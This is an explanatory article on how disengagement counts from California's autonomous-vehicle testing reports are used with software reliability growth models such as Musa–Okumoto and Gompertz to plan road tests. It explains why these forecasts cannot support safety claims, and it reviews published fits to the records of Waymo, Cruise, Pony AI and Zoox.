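# Disengagement trends and software reliability growth models in autonomous vehicle testing: planning tests and supporting safety claims

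## What disengagements are and what their trend is used for

Companies that develop self-driving cars test them on public roads, usually with a trained safety driver at the wheel who supervises the vehicle and takes over when needed. A disengagement is a switch from automated to human driving during such a test. In 2014 California began requiring every company with a testing permit to report its disengagements yearly. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published these reports for more than a decade, until it adopted rules in 2026 that replace them with other measures. A company's disengagement rate is its number of disengagements divided by the miles it drove in automated mode. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes an obvious downward trend in that rate as the technology matures.

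People use this falling curve to estimate how much more testing a vehicle will need and to judge whether it is safe enough. In early 2017, Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, cited its latest California report as one indication that its testing was making progress (Waymo, 2017). A year later, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog cited the next round of reports as evidence that the technology was not safe enough to operate without a human driver who could take control.

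To plan further testing, a test manager has to book vehicles, drivers and months of road time. The manager therefore wants to forecast, for example, how many disengagements the next 10,000 miles will bring, or how many miles the team must drive before the rate drops to a target. These forecasts use data on past disengagements to predict future ones, and the manager can check them fairly soon, once the fleet has driven the miles. If a forecast was poor, the programme runs late or over budget.

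Deciding whether the vehicle is safe enough requires a safety claim, meaning a statement, with a specified confidence, that the rate of crashes, injuries or deaths is below a specified bound. These events are different from the disengagements in the reports, and much rarer. The claim also has to hold for the software now in the car and for particular operating conditions (the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which the vehicle drives). An assessor cannot test the claim by releasing the vehicle and waiting, because any error would be discovered through crashes.

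Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction. They forecast disengagements using software reliability growth models, which extrapolate how failures become rarer as engineers find and fix faults. They consider these forecasts valuable for planning road tests but reject them as a basis for deciding that a vehicle is safe.

California's current rules also treat the amount of testing and the case for safety as separate requirements. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the maker of a light vehicle must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before applying for commercial deployment. It must also prepare a safety case, which the DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system "does not pose an unreasonable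 risk of accident, death, injury".

A regulator can also restrict vehicles that have already driven extensively. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after recent incidents, calling its vehicles an "imminent hazard" there. The rules define that phrase as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue while the department investigates. The decision concerned freeways and the vehicles as they were that month.

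### What counts as a disengagement

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines a disengagement as a deactivation of the automated mode either "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when safe operation requires the test driver to switch the mode off and take control immediately. Under this wording, a takeover because the driver's shift is over does not need to be reported. For the second condition, the company that files the report decides whether safety required the takeover.

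The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old requirement more broadly than its text does, as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". If one company had followed the text and another had followed this description, they would have filed different counts for identical driving.

Either the system or the safety driver can start a disengagement. Zhao and colleagues call it passive when the system does, for example when heavy rain degrades a sensor, an alarm sounds, and the driver takes the wheel. In an active disengagement, the driver steps in although the system has detected no problem, for example by braking when a van pulls out of a parking space and the driver judges that the car is not slowing enough. Both kinds add one to the count, and both depend on the driver reacting quickly and correctly.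 But the number of passive disengagements depends on what the vehicle's monitoring can detect, while the number of active ones depends on what the driver notices and how cautious the driver is.

California had to broaden its definition of a disengagement when it allowed tests with nobody in the driver's seat. Since April 2018, the definition has also covered cases where a driverless vehicle's automated mode must be turned off for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. A remote operator or a passenger can start such a disengagement.

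### What the California reports contain and leave out

The original rule took effect on 16 September 2014, and Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprinted it in full. The DMV's amendments took effect on 1 April 2018, and the contents of the reports changed in ways that affect any analysis combining the early and later years.

| Item | From September 2014 | From April 2018 |
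|---|---|---|
| Disengagements | Total for each month, with circumstances | Circumstances of disengagements, on a standard form; no monthly summary required |
| Place | Type of road or parking facility | The same |
| Cause | Facts such as weather, road surface, construction or a collision | The same plus traffic, in language a non-technical reader can follow |
| Planned test of the technology? | Required | Dropped |
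| Who started it | Not required | System, safety driver, remote operator or passenger |
| Time from alert to human control | Required | Dropped |
| Automated miles on public roads | Each vehicle, each month | The same |

For the years before 2018, separating passive from active disengagements depends on information the companies volunteered. The records are most consistent for each vehicle's monthly mileage.

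California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) records that the department removed two further items from its draft rule. One was whether a disengagement was safety-related or a planned test, and the other was the type of incident the takeover had prevented. The second item would have come closest to connecting a disengagement with a possible crash. Without it, ten reported disengagements could be ten near-crashes or ten routine precautions, and only the free-text descriptions can help distinguish them.

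Each report covers 1 December to 30 November and is due on 1 January. A company's first report covers the period from the date of its permit to November of the following year, so it can span nearly two years. Companies that received a permit in 2023 did not have to file their first report until January 2025.

The larger gaps concern where and how the driving takes place. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), companies do not have to report driving on private roads, testing in other states or testing in simulation. They also leave out systems below Level 3 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged. Companies also do not have to report disengagements that occur under a deployment permit, which covers operation outside the testing programme.

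Because of this last exclusion, the series covers only part of the driving done by a company that runs a driverless service. All the test fleets in California together logged a little over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. Waymo's cumulative count of miles without a human driver in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area rose from 91.4 million by December 2025 to 149.5 million by June 2026. That increase of about 58 million miles in six months is more than six times what all the testers reported for a whole year. Waymo does not split these miles by type of permit, so some may count as testing, but testing on the scale of recent years could account for only a small part of them.

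A company that moves its mature software into service therefore removes that software's miles from the series. The remaining miles may come from newer software or from cars being tested on unfamiliar streets. The company's published disengagement rate could rise while its passenger service improved, or fall because it had stopped testing on its hardest routes.

The mix within the test miles has also shifted. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) reports 9,068,861 miles in the year to November 2023, 5.8 million with a safety driver and 3.3 million without. For more than a third of those miles, no one was at the wheel to start an active disengagement.

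California DMV (2019) cautioned that the reports were not intended to compare one company with another or to "reach broad conclusions on technological capabilities". The DMV repeated the warning in 2024, and in 2026 it called the reports "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". For example, one company might have two disengagements in 10,000 miles of quiet suburb, while another has ten in 10,000 miles of city centre with drivers under orders to intervene early. These rates don't show which car drives better, because the roads and the drivers' instructions differ. Following a single company over time avoids some of this problem, but only while its roads and instructions stay roughly the same.

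### Rates, chance and confidence

Suppose a car has four disengagements in 20,000 automated miles. Its disengagement rate is 4/20,000, or 0.0002 per mile. Companies and newspapers often quote the inverse, 5,000 miles per disengagement.

Some of the movement in such a figure is chance. The usual way to describe this is a Poisson process, in which events occur at a constant average rate and what happens on one stretch of road has no influence on the next. If the rate is λ per mile and the car drives *n* miles, the expected number of events is μ = λ*n*, and the probability of seeing exactly *k* of them is

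$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^{k}}{k!}$$

At a rate of 0.0002 disengagements per mile, 10,000 miles bring two disengagements on average. The chance of none is 13.5%, and the chance of four or more is 14.3%. So a team that logs four disengagements in one stretch of 10,000 miles and none in the next may have improved its software or changed nothing. A planner can forecast about two disengagements in the next 10,000 miles and, with a probability of roughly 95%, no more than four. Growth models based on the Poisson process keep the Poisson distribution for these counts but let the rate λ fall as testing goes on.

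If the car drives for a long time with no disengagement, the estimated rate is zero. That estimate is not believable, but the run does support an upper bound on the true rate. If the true rate were 0.0002 per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a disengagement would be $e^{-0.0002n}$, which falls to 5% at about 15,000 miles. After 15,000 miles without a disengagement, a statistician can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 5,000 miles. With one disengagement along the way, the same claim would require about 23,700 miles.

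The 95% here means that a car with a rate at or above the bound would get through such a run by luck at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. Assigning a probability to the rate requires Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior (a set of probabilities for the possible rates, fixed before the test) and updates it with the results. Zhao and colleagues stress that the two notions of confidence have radically different meanings, although people base decisions on both.

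Assessors who start with different priors can reach very different conclusions from the same test results. Suppose a car's rate is either one disengagement in 5,000 miles or one in 50,000. After 15,000 miles without a disengagement, an assessor who initially thought the two rates equally likely would give the lower rate a 94% probability. An assessor who had initially given it only a 10% chance would now give it 62%. When events are rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, so an assessor has to be able to defend that prior.

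The same arithmetic applies to crashes and deaths, but with far smaller rates. Zhao and colleagues mention one fatal event in 10 billion miles as a target that automated vehicles might eventually meet. To support that bound with 95% confidence by driving alone, a fleet would need to drive about 30 billion miles without a death. Waymo's entire driverless record up to June 2026 is 271 million miles, less than a hundredth of that distance. California's test fleets, at 9 million miles a year, would take more than 3,300 years. The calculation also assumes that the software and operating conditions stay the same throughout. Disengagements are frequent enough to show a trend within a few years of testing, which is largely why people have wanted to use them as a substitute for crashes.

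## How software reliability growth models work

Growth models come from ordinary software testing, where engineers distinguish a fault from a failure. A fault is a defect in the program, and a failure is an instance of the program doing the wrong thing because of that defect. For example, a self-driving car's software might have a fault that makes it misjudge cyclists riding against traffic, but the car could drive for months before it meets such a cyclist and the failure occurs.

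Engineers then trace the fault, change the software and send the car out again until the next failure reveals another fault. A growth model extrapolates the trend in the distances between successive failures, for example to predict the median number of miles before the next failure (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*). For road tests, analysts treat each disengagement as a failure.

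Failures become rarer for two reasons. Each successful fix removes a fault, and the remaining faults tend to be ones that seldom cause failures, because those that often do showed up early. The models differ largely in how they treat this second effect. Lyu (2002), in *Software Reliability Theory*, dates the first models made for software to the early 1970s. There are now more than a hundred, according to *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models for Forecasting* (2025).

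### What the models take for granted

Software reliability growth models assume that testing resembles later use. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) describes use with an operational profile, a list of the inputs a program receives and how often each occurs. For a car, the profile corresponds to its operating conditions. A curve fitted to suburban miles cannot predict a jump in the disengagement rate when the fleet moves to a city centre. *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, reviewed the technical papers and found that they rarely mention how well tests correspond to customers' use.

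The models also assume that fixes mostly work. In the simplest ones, every fix immediately removes one fault and adds none. Musa and Ackerman allow late or imperfect fixes if the analyst doesn't count repeats of a failure that hasn't been fixed yet, but California's disengagement counts include those repeats.

A precautionary takeover may happen without any fault for engineers to fix. If such takeovers happen once every 10,000 miles regardless of the software, the disengagement rate can never fall below one per 10,000 miles. In the usual growth models, however, the rate falls towards zero.

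The third assumption concerns the unit of testing effort. Early modellers used calendar time until Musa argued in 1975 for using the time a processor spends running the program, since a program can fail only while it is running. Lyu reports that this change simplified the models and improved their predictions. For cars, *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events* (Merkel, 2018) uses distance driven, because early road testing was irregular and filled only a small part of each month, so disengagements did not arrive at random over calendar time.

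Miles measure how much the car has been exposed to traffic, but not necessarily how much work the engineers have done. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) separate the two by letting the disengagement rate per thousand miles change with the calendar date and using daily mileage to determine how many disengagements that rate produces. If a fleet parks for six months while its engineers keep working, its disengagement rate can be lower when it returns under this model, whereas a model based on miles alone would leave the rate unchanged.

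### The Musa–Okumoto model

Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, proposed the model that recurs most often in work on disengagements. It has two constants. The first, λ0, is the failure rate when testing starts. The second, *r*, sets how quickly the rate declines as failures accumulate. After *m* failures the rate is

$$\lambda = \lambda_0 e^{-rm}$$

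With *r* = 0.005, each failure and its fix lower the rate by about half a percent of its current value, so early fixes lower it by more than later ones do.

A planner needs the rate in terms of miles driven, written τ. The rate is the number of new failures per additional mile, so

$$\frac{dm}{d\tau} = \lambda_0 e^{-rm}$$

Multiplying both sides by $e^{rm}$ and integrating from the start of testing, when *m* and τ are both zero, gives

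$$\frac{e^{rm}-1}{r} = \lambda_0\tau$$

and solving for *m* gives the expected number of failures after τ miles:

$$m(\tau) = \frac{1}{r}\ln(1+\lambda_0 r\tau)$$

The slope of this curve is the failure rate at τ miles, $\lambda_0/(1+\lambda_0 r\tau)$. Its inverse is the number of miles per failure:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda(\tau)} = \frac{1}{\lambda_0} + r\tau$$

Miles per failure therefore increase linearly with miles driven, starting at 1/λ0 and rising by *r* miles with each mile of testing.

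A hypothetical car with λ0 = 0.002 disengagements per mile and *r* = 0.005 starts at 500 miles per disengagement. Each 1,000 miles of testing raises that figure by five.

| Miles driven | Expected disengagements so far | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 139 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 277 | 2,000 |
| 700,000 | 416 | 4,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 480 | 5,500 |

Each doubling of the miles per disengagement takes about 139 disengagements but twice as many miles as the previous doubling, because engineers learn from failures, and failures become rarer.

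Dividing the million miles by the 480 disengagements gives about 2,100 miles per disengagement. This is much worse than the 5,500 the car has reached by then, because the average includes miles driven on the early, faulty versions. A growth model estimates the current rate instead, which is a large part of its appeal to a test manager.

The 480 is an expected value. Even if the analyst knew both constants exactly, the actual count would vary by chance, falling between about 437 and 523 in 95% of such programmes. The model calculates the failure rate from the expected number of failures, so a month that happens to have no disengagements changes the forecast only when the analyst fits the constants again.

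Under this model, failures never stop. After ten million miles, the invented car would have had about 923 disengagements and would still have one every 50,500 miles.

### Other models and the futures they imply

Other growth models can fit the same early data closely and then diverge. In the table, *n* is the number of failures seen so far, and the remaining letters are constants that the analyst estimates separately for each model.

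| Model | Formula | Far future |
|---|---|---|
| Musa–Okumoto | Expected failures: $\frac{1}{r}\ln(1+\lambda_0 r\tau)$ | Failures never stop; miles per failure grow in proportion to miles driven |
| Goel–Okumoto | Expected failures: $a(1-e^{-b\tau})$ | Failures stop at about *a*; the rate falls exponentially |
| Duane | Expected failures: $c\tau^{d}$, with *d* between 0 and 1 | Failures never stop; miles per failure grow as $\tau^{1-d}$ |
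| Littlewood | Rate: $\frac{(N-n)\alpha}{\beta+\tau}$ | Failures stop at *N*, but the last faults can take very long to appear |
| Littlewood–Verrall | Rate just after the latest fix: $\frac{\alpha}{\beta_1+\beta_2(n+1)}$ | Failures never stop; miles per failure grow roughly as the square root of miles driven |
| Gompertz | Expected failures: $Ak^{g^{\tau}}$, with *k* and *g* between 0 and 1 | Failures stop at about *A*; the rate may rise before it falls |

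Goel and Okumoto's model, published in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures* (1979), assumes that a program has a limited number of faults. Each is equally likely to cause a failure, so each fix lowers the failure rate by the same amount, whereas in the Musa–Okumoto model each fix lowers it by the same percentage. Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models*, points out that under Goel and Okumoto's assumptions a program has a real chance of already being free of faults. After τ miles, the probability that it will never fail again is $e^{-ae^{-b\tau}}$.

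The invented car shows how much this choice can affect a forecast. Suppose it has driven 100,000 miles with 139 disengagements, as the Musa–Okumoto curve predicts. A Goel–Okumoto curve with *a* = 255 and *b* = 0.00000784 starts at the same rate and reaches the same total. Over those 100,000 miles, the two curves never differ by more than two disengagements, far less than random variation would produce. By one million miles, the Musa–Okumoto curve predicts a total of 480 disengagements and the Goel–Okumoto curve 255. At that point, the predicted distance between disengagements is 5,500 miles under Musa–Okumoto and about 1.3 million miles under Goel–Okumoto.

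Duane's model began with a 1964 observation that the cumulative number of hardware failures tended to follow a power of the operating time. Abdel-Ghaly notes that the model's failure rate is infinite at the start of testing and zero after infinite time, which is not true of any real system, although the curve may still describe the period in between. Its long-run forecasts are more pessimistic than Musa–Okumoto's. With *d* = 0.5, the miles per failure double only when the total distance has quadrupled.

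Littlewood objected to treating all faults as equal. In his 1981 model, each of the *N* original faults has its own rate, drawn at random from a gamma distribution with parameters α and β. Faults with high rates tend to cause failures first, so the average rate of a surviving fault falls with the miles driven, τ, and equals α/(β+τ). The estimated failure rate falls between failures as well as at each fix, because each mile without a failure is some evidence that the remaining faults have low rates.

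Littlewood and Verrall's earlier model, from 1973, treats the effect of each repair as uncertain by drawing a new failure rate at random after each one. If β2 is positive, later rates tend to be lower, but any single rate may be higher than the last, which Lyu describes as allowing for a repair that makes the program less reliable. The square-root growth in the table is a long-run average and requires α to be greater than 1, because otherwise the expected distance to the next failure is infinite.

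The Gompertz curve is S-shaped if *k* is below about 0.37. Failures come slowly at first, speed up as testing becomes more effective, then slow down again. With a larger *k*, the failure rate falls from the beginning. In its usual form, the curve starts at *Ak* failures before the car has moved. Hong and colleagues subtract *Ak* so that the curve starts at zero, which lowers the eventual total to *A*(1−*k*).

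An S-shaped curve can result from the unit used to measure testing. According to *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009), such curves generally appear when the analyst measures testing in calendar time. A company that expands from three cars to fifty will have more disengagements each month even if its software never gets worse, but its disengagements per mile may decline steadily over the same period.

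### Fitting the constants to data

The usual way to choose the constants is maximum likelihood, which means taking the values under which the observed failures would have been most probable. If the failures happened at cumulative distances $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$, the formula in *Monitoring Software Reliability using Statistical Process control* (2011) is

$$L = e^{-m(s_n)}\prod_{k=1}^{n}\lambda(s_k)$$

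The product is large when the model has a high failure rate at the distances where failures happened. The first factor shrinks as the total number of failures expected under the model grows. If the car has kept driving since its last failure, the total distance *T* replaces $s_n$ in that factor. A computer then searches for the values of the constants that make *L* as large as possible.

For Musa–Okumoto, setting the derivatives of *L* to zero shows that the fitted curve must pass exactly through the observed total number of failures at *T*. The spacing of the failures then determines how much the curve bends. If they cluster near the start, the estimate of *r* is large. If they are as frequent at the end as at the start, the best fit shows no reliability growth.

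Estimates can also be badly wrong. Abdel-Ghaly explains that the Jelinski–Moranda model, a close relative of Goel–Okumoto, estimates an infinite number of faults if the gaps between failures don't tend to lengthen. Lyu mentions that the estimated total can also be barely above the number of failures already seen, which makes the program look as if it has few faults left.

Musa and Ackerman give an example of a well-behaved fit. After 98 failures in system testing, a finite-fault model equivalent to Goel–Okumoto estimated 105 total failures, with 95% limits of 101 and 115. It estimated the current rate at 0.85 failures per processor hour, with limits of 0.47 and 1.47. The limits on the total are within about 10% of the estimate, but the upper limit on the rate is about three times the lower, because the rate depends on the few faults that are left.

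Least squares is the other common method. The analyst plots cumulative failures against cumulative miles and chooses the constants that minimise the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the curve:

$$\sum_i \bigl(M_i - m(\tau_i)\bigr)^2$$

Here $M_i$ is the total number of failures by the end of month *i*, and $\tau_i$ is the total distance by then. Merkel used this method because the public data gave monthly mileage, whereas the published likelihood solutions for Musa–Okumoto needed the distance between individual disengagements. The errors in the cumulative totals are not independent, because ten extra disengagements that occur by chance in March remain in every later total. Software that treats the errors as independent will usually report confidence limits that are too narrow. The method also gives months with little driving the same weight as busy ones.

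Maximum likelihood still works with monthly totals. In a Poisson model, the expected count for month *i* is $m(\tau_i)-m(\tau_{i-1})$, and the Poisson formula gives the probability of the observed count. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all months, so it doesn't require individual distances.

### Why no model has proved best

Researchers have been looking for the model that predicts best since the late 1970s. Abdel-Ghaly ran about a dozen models on real failure data and found that their accuracy varied too much to trust any one of them everywhere. Nine years later Brocklehurst (1995), in *Software reliability prediction*, still knew of no model that predicted well on all data sets. Some evidence favours particular curves. Merkel chose Musa–Okumoto and Gompertz because Ullah, Morisio and Vetro had found that these two fitted the histories of real software projects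 best. But fitting past data well is weaker evidence for a model than forecasting well, as the invented car's first 100,000 miles show.

A software reliability growth model that suits one project can fail on the next, partly because these models leave out many factors that affect failures. Lyu mentions the operating environment and the way a program handles its own internal errors, both of which vary between projects.

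Lyu cites a result by Miller that a single record of failures cannot distinguish between certain types of model, even in principle. *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models* (Huynh, 2026) gives a practical example. A curve fitted to 14 days of failures from an IBM program bent upwards throughout, as if failures were becoming ever more frequent. When the same curve was extended to 21 days without any new data, it began to bend downwards at about day 14.6, forming an S. Huynh also tested a procedure for inferring how many times the true curve changes the direction in which it bends. On 200 simulated histories of one type, the procedure gave a single answer only 22 times, and 11 of those answers were wrong.

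More data would help, but companies tend to keep their failure records private. Shape of Code's *Good enough reliability models* (2024) argues that there is too little public data to show that any proposed model consistently predicts better than the others. In *Deep Synthetic Cross-Project Approaches for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, Kim, Ryu and Baik (2025) tried to make up for the shortage by generating artificial failure histories from four standard growth models and training a neural network on them. On 60 real data sets, the network's predictions were up to 23.3% more accurate than traditional models' predictions, although too much artificial data could make the network less accurate.

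Zhao and colleagues recommend fitting several models to the same vehicle's record and comparing how well each has predicted it so far, rather than choosing the model with the most believable assumptions. Judging by assumptions might favour a model without a final failure, for instance, because it seems reasonable that a car on public roads will never run out of strange situations. They report that comparing models by plausibility has been a poor guide for conventional software, and they expect it to be harder still for cars whose driving software learns from data, since outsiders know little about how that learning works.

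## Fitting the models to the California reports

The standard methods for fitting a growth model use the distance the fleet had driven at each disengagement. The California reports give mileage only by the month, so a disengagement on 12 March could have happened after the fleet had driven 200 miles that month or 20,000. Analysts have dealt with the missing distances in different ways.

Merkel's least-squares fit to monthly running totals requires no guesses about when in the month the disengagements happened.

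Zhao and colleagues used software that requires the distance between one disengagement and the next, but they had only Waymo's monthly totals, which covered 528 disengagements over 51 months. They therefore placed each month's disengagements at random over that month's miles, as in a Poisson process. For a month with five disengagements in 30,000 miles, this means drawing five random numbers between 0 and 30,000. They repeated the draw to check how much their results depended on the random placement.

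This procedure preserves the monthly counts, but the timing of takeovers within each month is invented. If all five takeovers happened on one foggy morning, the draw would still spread them over the whole month, and the resulting data would look more like a Poisson process than the real takeovers did.

From December 2017 the reports include the exact date of each disengagement, according to *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025), which describes a public repository of such data. Hong and colleagues used these dates and divided each vehicle's monthly mileage evenly among the days of the month. A car that drove 900 miles in June therefore counts as driving 30 miles a day, even if it was off the road for three weeks. Zheng, Lu and colleagues made the same assumption in *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) when they fitted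 a growth curve to Waymo's records.

Spreading each month's miles evenly probably does little harm as long as the disengagement rate changes slowly, because moving miles from one week to another then barely changes the expected number of disengagements for the month. The even spread could matter if a mid-month software release changed the rate suddenly.

As a simpler remedy, Merkel proposed that companies report the fleet's cumulative mileage at each disengagement. This would add one number per event and make the guesswork unnecessary.

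### Musa–Okumoto and Gompertz on Waymo and Cruise

Twenty companies reported on their testing for 2017, but only two had driven enough for Merkel's analysis. Waymo had covered more than 1.4 million miles since 2014, and Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, about 141,000 since 2015. No other company had reached 10,000 miles. Merkel counted every reported disengagement, including any that were only precautions.

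Merkel compared the fits by their standard error of estimate, which is roughly the typical gap between an observed running total and the curve.

| Model | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Musa–Okumoto | 2.501 | 2.468 |
| Gompertz | 5.699 | 7.553 |

Musa–Okumoto came much closer to the data than Gompertz did for both companies, although it has only two adjustable constants and Gompertz has three. Merkel attributes the difference to Gompertz's S-shaped curve, which suits projects whose testers are slow to start finding faults. Cars on public roads meet difficult situations from the first day.

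A close fit to running totals is a fairly weak test, however, because many curves can follow a smooth rising line. The Cruise fit also depends heavily on early months with little driving.

Merkel therefore tried a harder test, fitting the curves to the first two-thirds of the months and comparing their forecasts with the remaining third. The Musa–Okumoto model predicted too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise. Merkel considered both forecasts surprisingly good given the gaps in the data. But with only one forecast per company and errors in opposite directions, the test cannot show whether the model tends to predict too few disengagements. Zhao and colleagues later made a new forecast after each Waymo disengagement, which gives a much better basis for judging this.

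Waymo reduced its driving in California late in the period while Cruise increased its own, so forecasting the last third of the months meant forecasting a much larger share of the total miles for Cruise than for Waymo. The confidence limits on the Cruise forecast were particularly wide.

The Gompertz model gave no forecast to compare, because the fitting software could not find a plausible curve for either company's shortened record. One likely reason is that the model has to estimate the eventual total number of disengagements, and a record that has not begun to level off contains little information about that total. A test manager who wants a forecast early in a programme will often have this kind of record.

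### Individual vehicles and dates

Hong and colleagues studied disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019. Of the 34 companies that reported any in that period, they chose four that had tested extensively: Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. They treated each vehicle's disengagements as a separate record of repeated events and tested whether some cars had more than their mileage would explain. They found no sign of this, so a single curve can reasonably describe a company's whole fleet.

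They fitted Musa–Okumoto, Gompertz and a Weibull growth curve. For a car driving 1,000 miles a day, the Weibull curve gives an expected total of $a(1-e^{-bt^{c}})$ disengagements after *t* days, which has the same form as Goel–Okumoto when *c* = 1. They also fitted a spline, a flexible curve built by adding several rising pieces together. No piece can have a negative weight, so the cumulative number of disengagements never falls, but the rate can rise and fall to fit the data.

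A more flexible curve will almost always fit more closely, so they compared the curves by the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

$$\text{AIC} = -2\ln L + 2p$$

Here *L* is the likelihood and *p* is the number of constants. A lower value is better, and the second term penalises a curve for each extra constant.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, returned to the same records with a simpler model. They added up each company's disengagements by month and assumed that the rate per mile changes by a fixed percentage every month:

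$$N_t \sim \text{Poisson}\left(x_t\,e^{\alpha+\beta t}\right)$$

Here $N_t$ is the number of disengagements in month *t* and $x_t$ is the miles driven. A negative β means that the rate is falling. The last two rows of the table come from this model, with ranges calculated from its standard errors. The other rows come from Hong and colleagues.

| | Waymo | Cruise | Pony AI | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
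| Vehicles | 123 | 304 | 23 | 32 |
| Automated miles | 2,710,136 | 1,278,661 | 190,871 | 97,780 |
| Disengagements | 224 | 154 | 43 | 58 |
| Disengagements per 1,000 miles | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.225 | 0.593 |
| Best of the three standard curves | Gompertz | Gompertz | Weibull | Musa–Okumoto |
| AIC of that curve | 2769.70 | 2047.42 | 498.73 | 687.69 |
| AIC of the spline | 2756.21 | 2046.09 | 479.73 | 688.78 |
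| Change in rate per month | −2.1% | −7.0% | −13.6% | +0.8% |
| Approximate 95% range | −5% to +1% | −9% to −5% | −20% to −6% | −4% to +5% |

Cruise has the clearest improvement. Hong and colleagues estimate that its disengagement rate fell from about 0.2 to about 0.05 per 1,000 miles over the two years, and the monthly model gives a similar decline of roughly 80%.

The evidence for Waymo is much weaker, even though it drove more than twice as far. Hong and colleagues say its rate started near 0.1 per 1,000 miles and fell to around 0.05. Their published constants for the Gompertz curve give a slightly different course, with the rate rising from 0.076 to 0.094 over the first eight months and then falling to 0.056.

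Pan and colleagues could not distinguish Waymo's trend from no change at all. The variance of its monthly counts around the trend was about twice what a Poisson process allows, a problem called overdispersion. Ignoring it would give the estimate of β, −0.021, a standard error of 0.011, which makes a decline look fairly likely. Allowing for it raises the standard error to 0.016, and the resulting range for the change over two years runs from a fall of about 70% to a rise of more than a quarter. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course for Waymo would be to keep monitoring rather than to report progress.

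They suggest that clusters of events, changes in the fleet or a different mix of routes could have caused the extra variation. Since Hong and colleagues found no differences between individual cars, a cause that affected many cars in the same month seems more likely than a few bad vehicles. The spline's AIC for Waymo is about 13 points below that of the best standard curve, which suggests that the rate changed in ways those curves cannot fit.

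Pony AI appears to have improved most. Hong and colleagues estimate that its rate fell from 10 disengagements per 1,000 miles to about 0.1. Much of this apparent improvement comes from two vehicles that drove only about 10 miles a day and accounted for all of the company's disengagements in the first 200 days. None of the standard curves fit the company's record well.

For Zoox, the best Musa–Okumoto fit has *r* = 0, which means a constant disengagement rate. The company had driven fewer than 100,000 miles, so a real trend could easily have gone undetected.

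Hong and colleagues also drew a 95% confidence band around each spline to check whether the standard curves were acceptable. For Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, the standard curves stayed inside the band. But in simulations with fleets of 50 to 1,000 vehicles, the band reliably excluded a badly wrong Gompertz curve only when the fleet was large. Zoox had 32 vehicles, so its result is weak evidence for any of the curves.

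Gompertz was the worse model for Waymo and Cruise in Merkel's study but the best standard curve for both in Hong and colleagues' study. These results are compatible because the studies used data from different years, and Merkel fitted Gompertz over miles, while Hong and colleagues fitted a version that starts at zero over calendar days. For Waymo, Gompertz also beat Musa–Okumoto by only 0.08 AIC points in the later study, far too little to prefer one over the other. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a review of statistical methods for vehicle testing, describes growth-model results on Waymo's disengagements as sensitive to the model used.

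Even the most recent of these fits uses records that end in November 2019. California has published six more years of reports since then.

### Separating the causes

Fitting one curve to all disengagements counts a software crash and an undetected pedestrian as the same kind of event. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, separated Waymo's San Francisco disengagements by cause and also compared crash rates. They chose cars that had safety drivers and had started operating between April 2019 and November 2022, so that they had each car's complete history. They plotted the disengagement rate against the cars' days in operation and against mileage.

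Disengagements that Waymo attributed to a "software discrepancy" occurred only between January 2021 and April 2022. Among cars that started between December 2020 and November 2021, the rate rose and then fell, with a clear decrease after about six months. Jäger and colleagues tried to fit a power law, the curve behind Duane's model, but it fitted badly because its rate can only rise or only fall. They concluded that they could not use it for forecasting. They name other curves that can rise and then fall, such as the inverse Weibull, but standard reliability software does not usually include them.

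They found no improvement in the rate of disengagements caused by a "perception discrepancy", in which a camera, radar or laser sensor fails to detect objects accurately. After a car's first 100 days, the rate was almost constant at about one such disengagement per car every four years. When plotted against mileage, the rate increased, most noticeably in cars that had driven more than 18,000 miles.

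The perception result needs some caution because a software update can reach new and old cars on the same day, when one has driven 500 miles and another 20,000. Plotting the rate against each car's mileage spreads the update's effect across the graph and can hide a real improvement. For software discrepancies, Jäger and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing cars that had started within a year of each other, but the cars in the perception analysis started over more than three years. The rise beyond 18,000 miles may also depend on a few heavily used cars.

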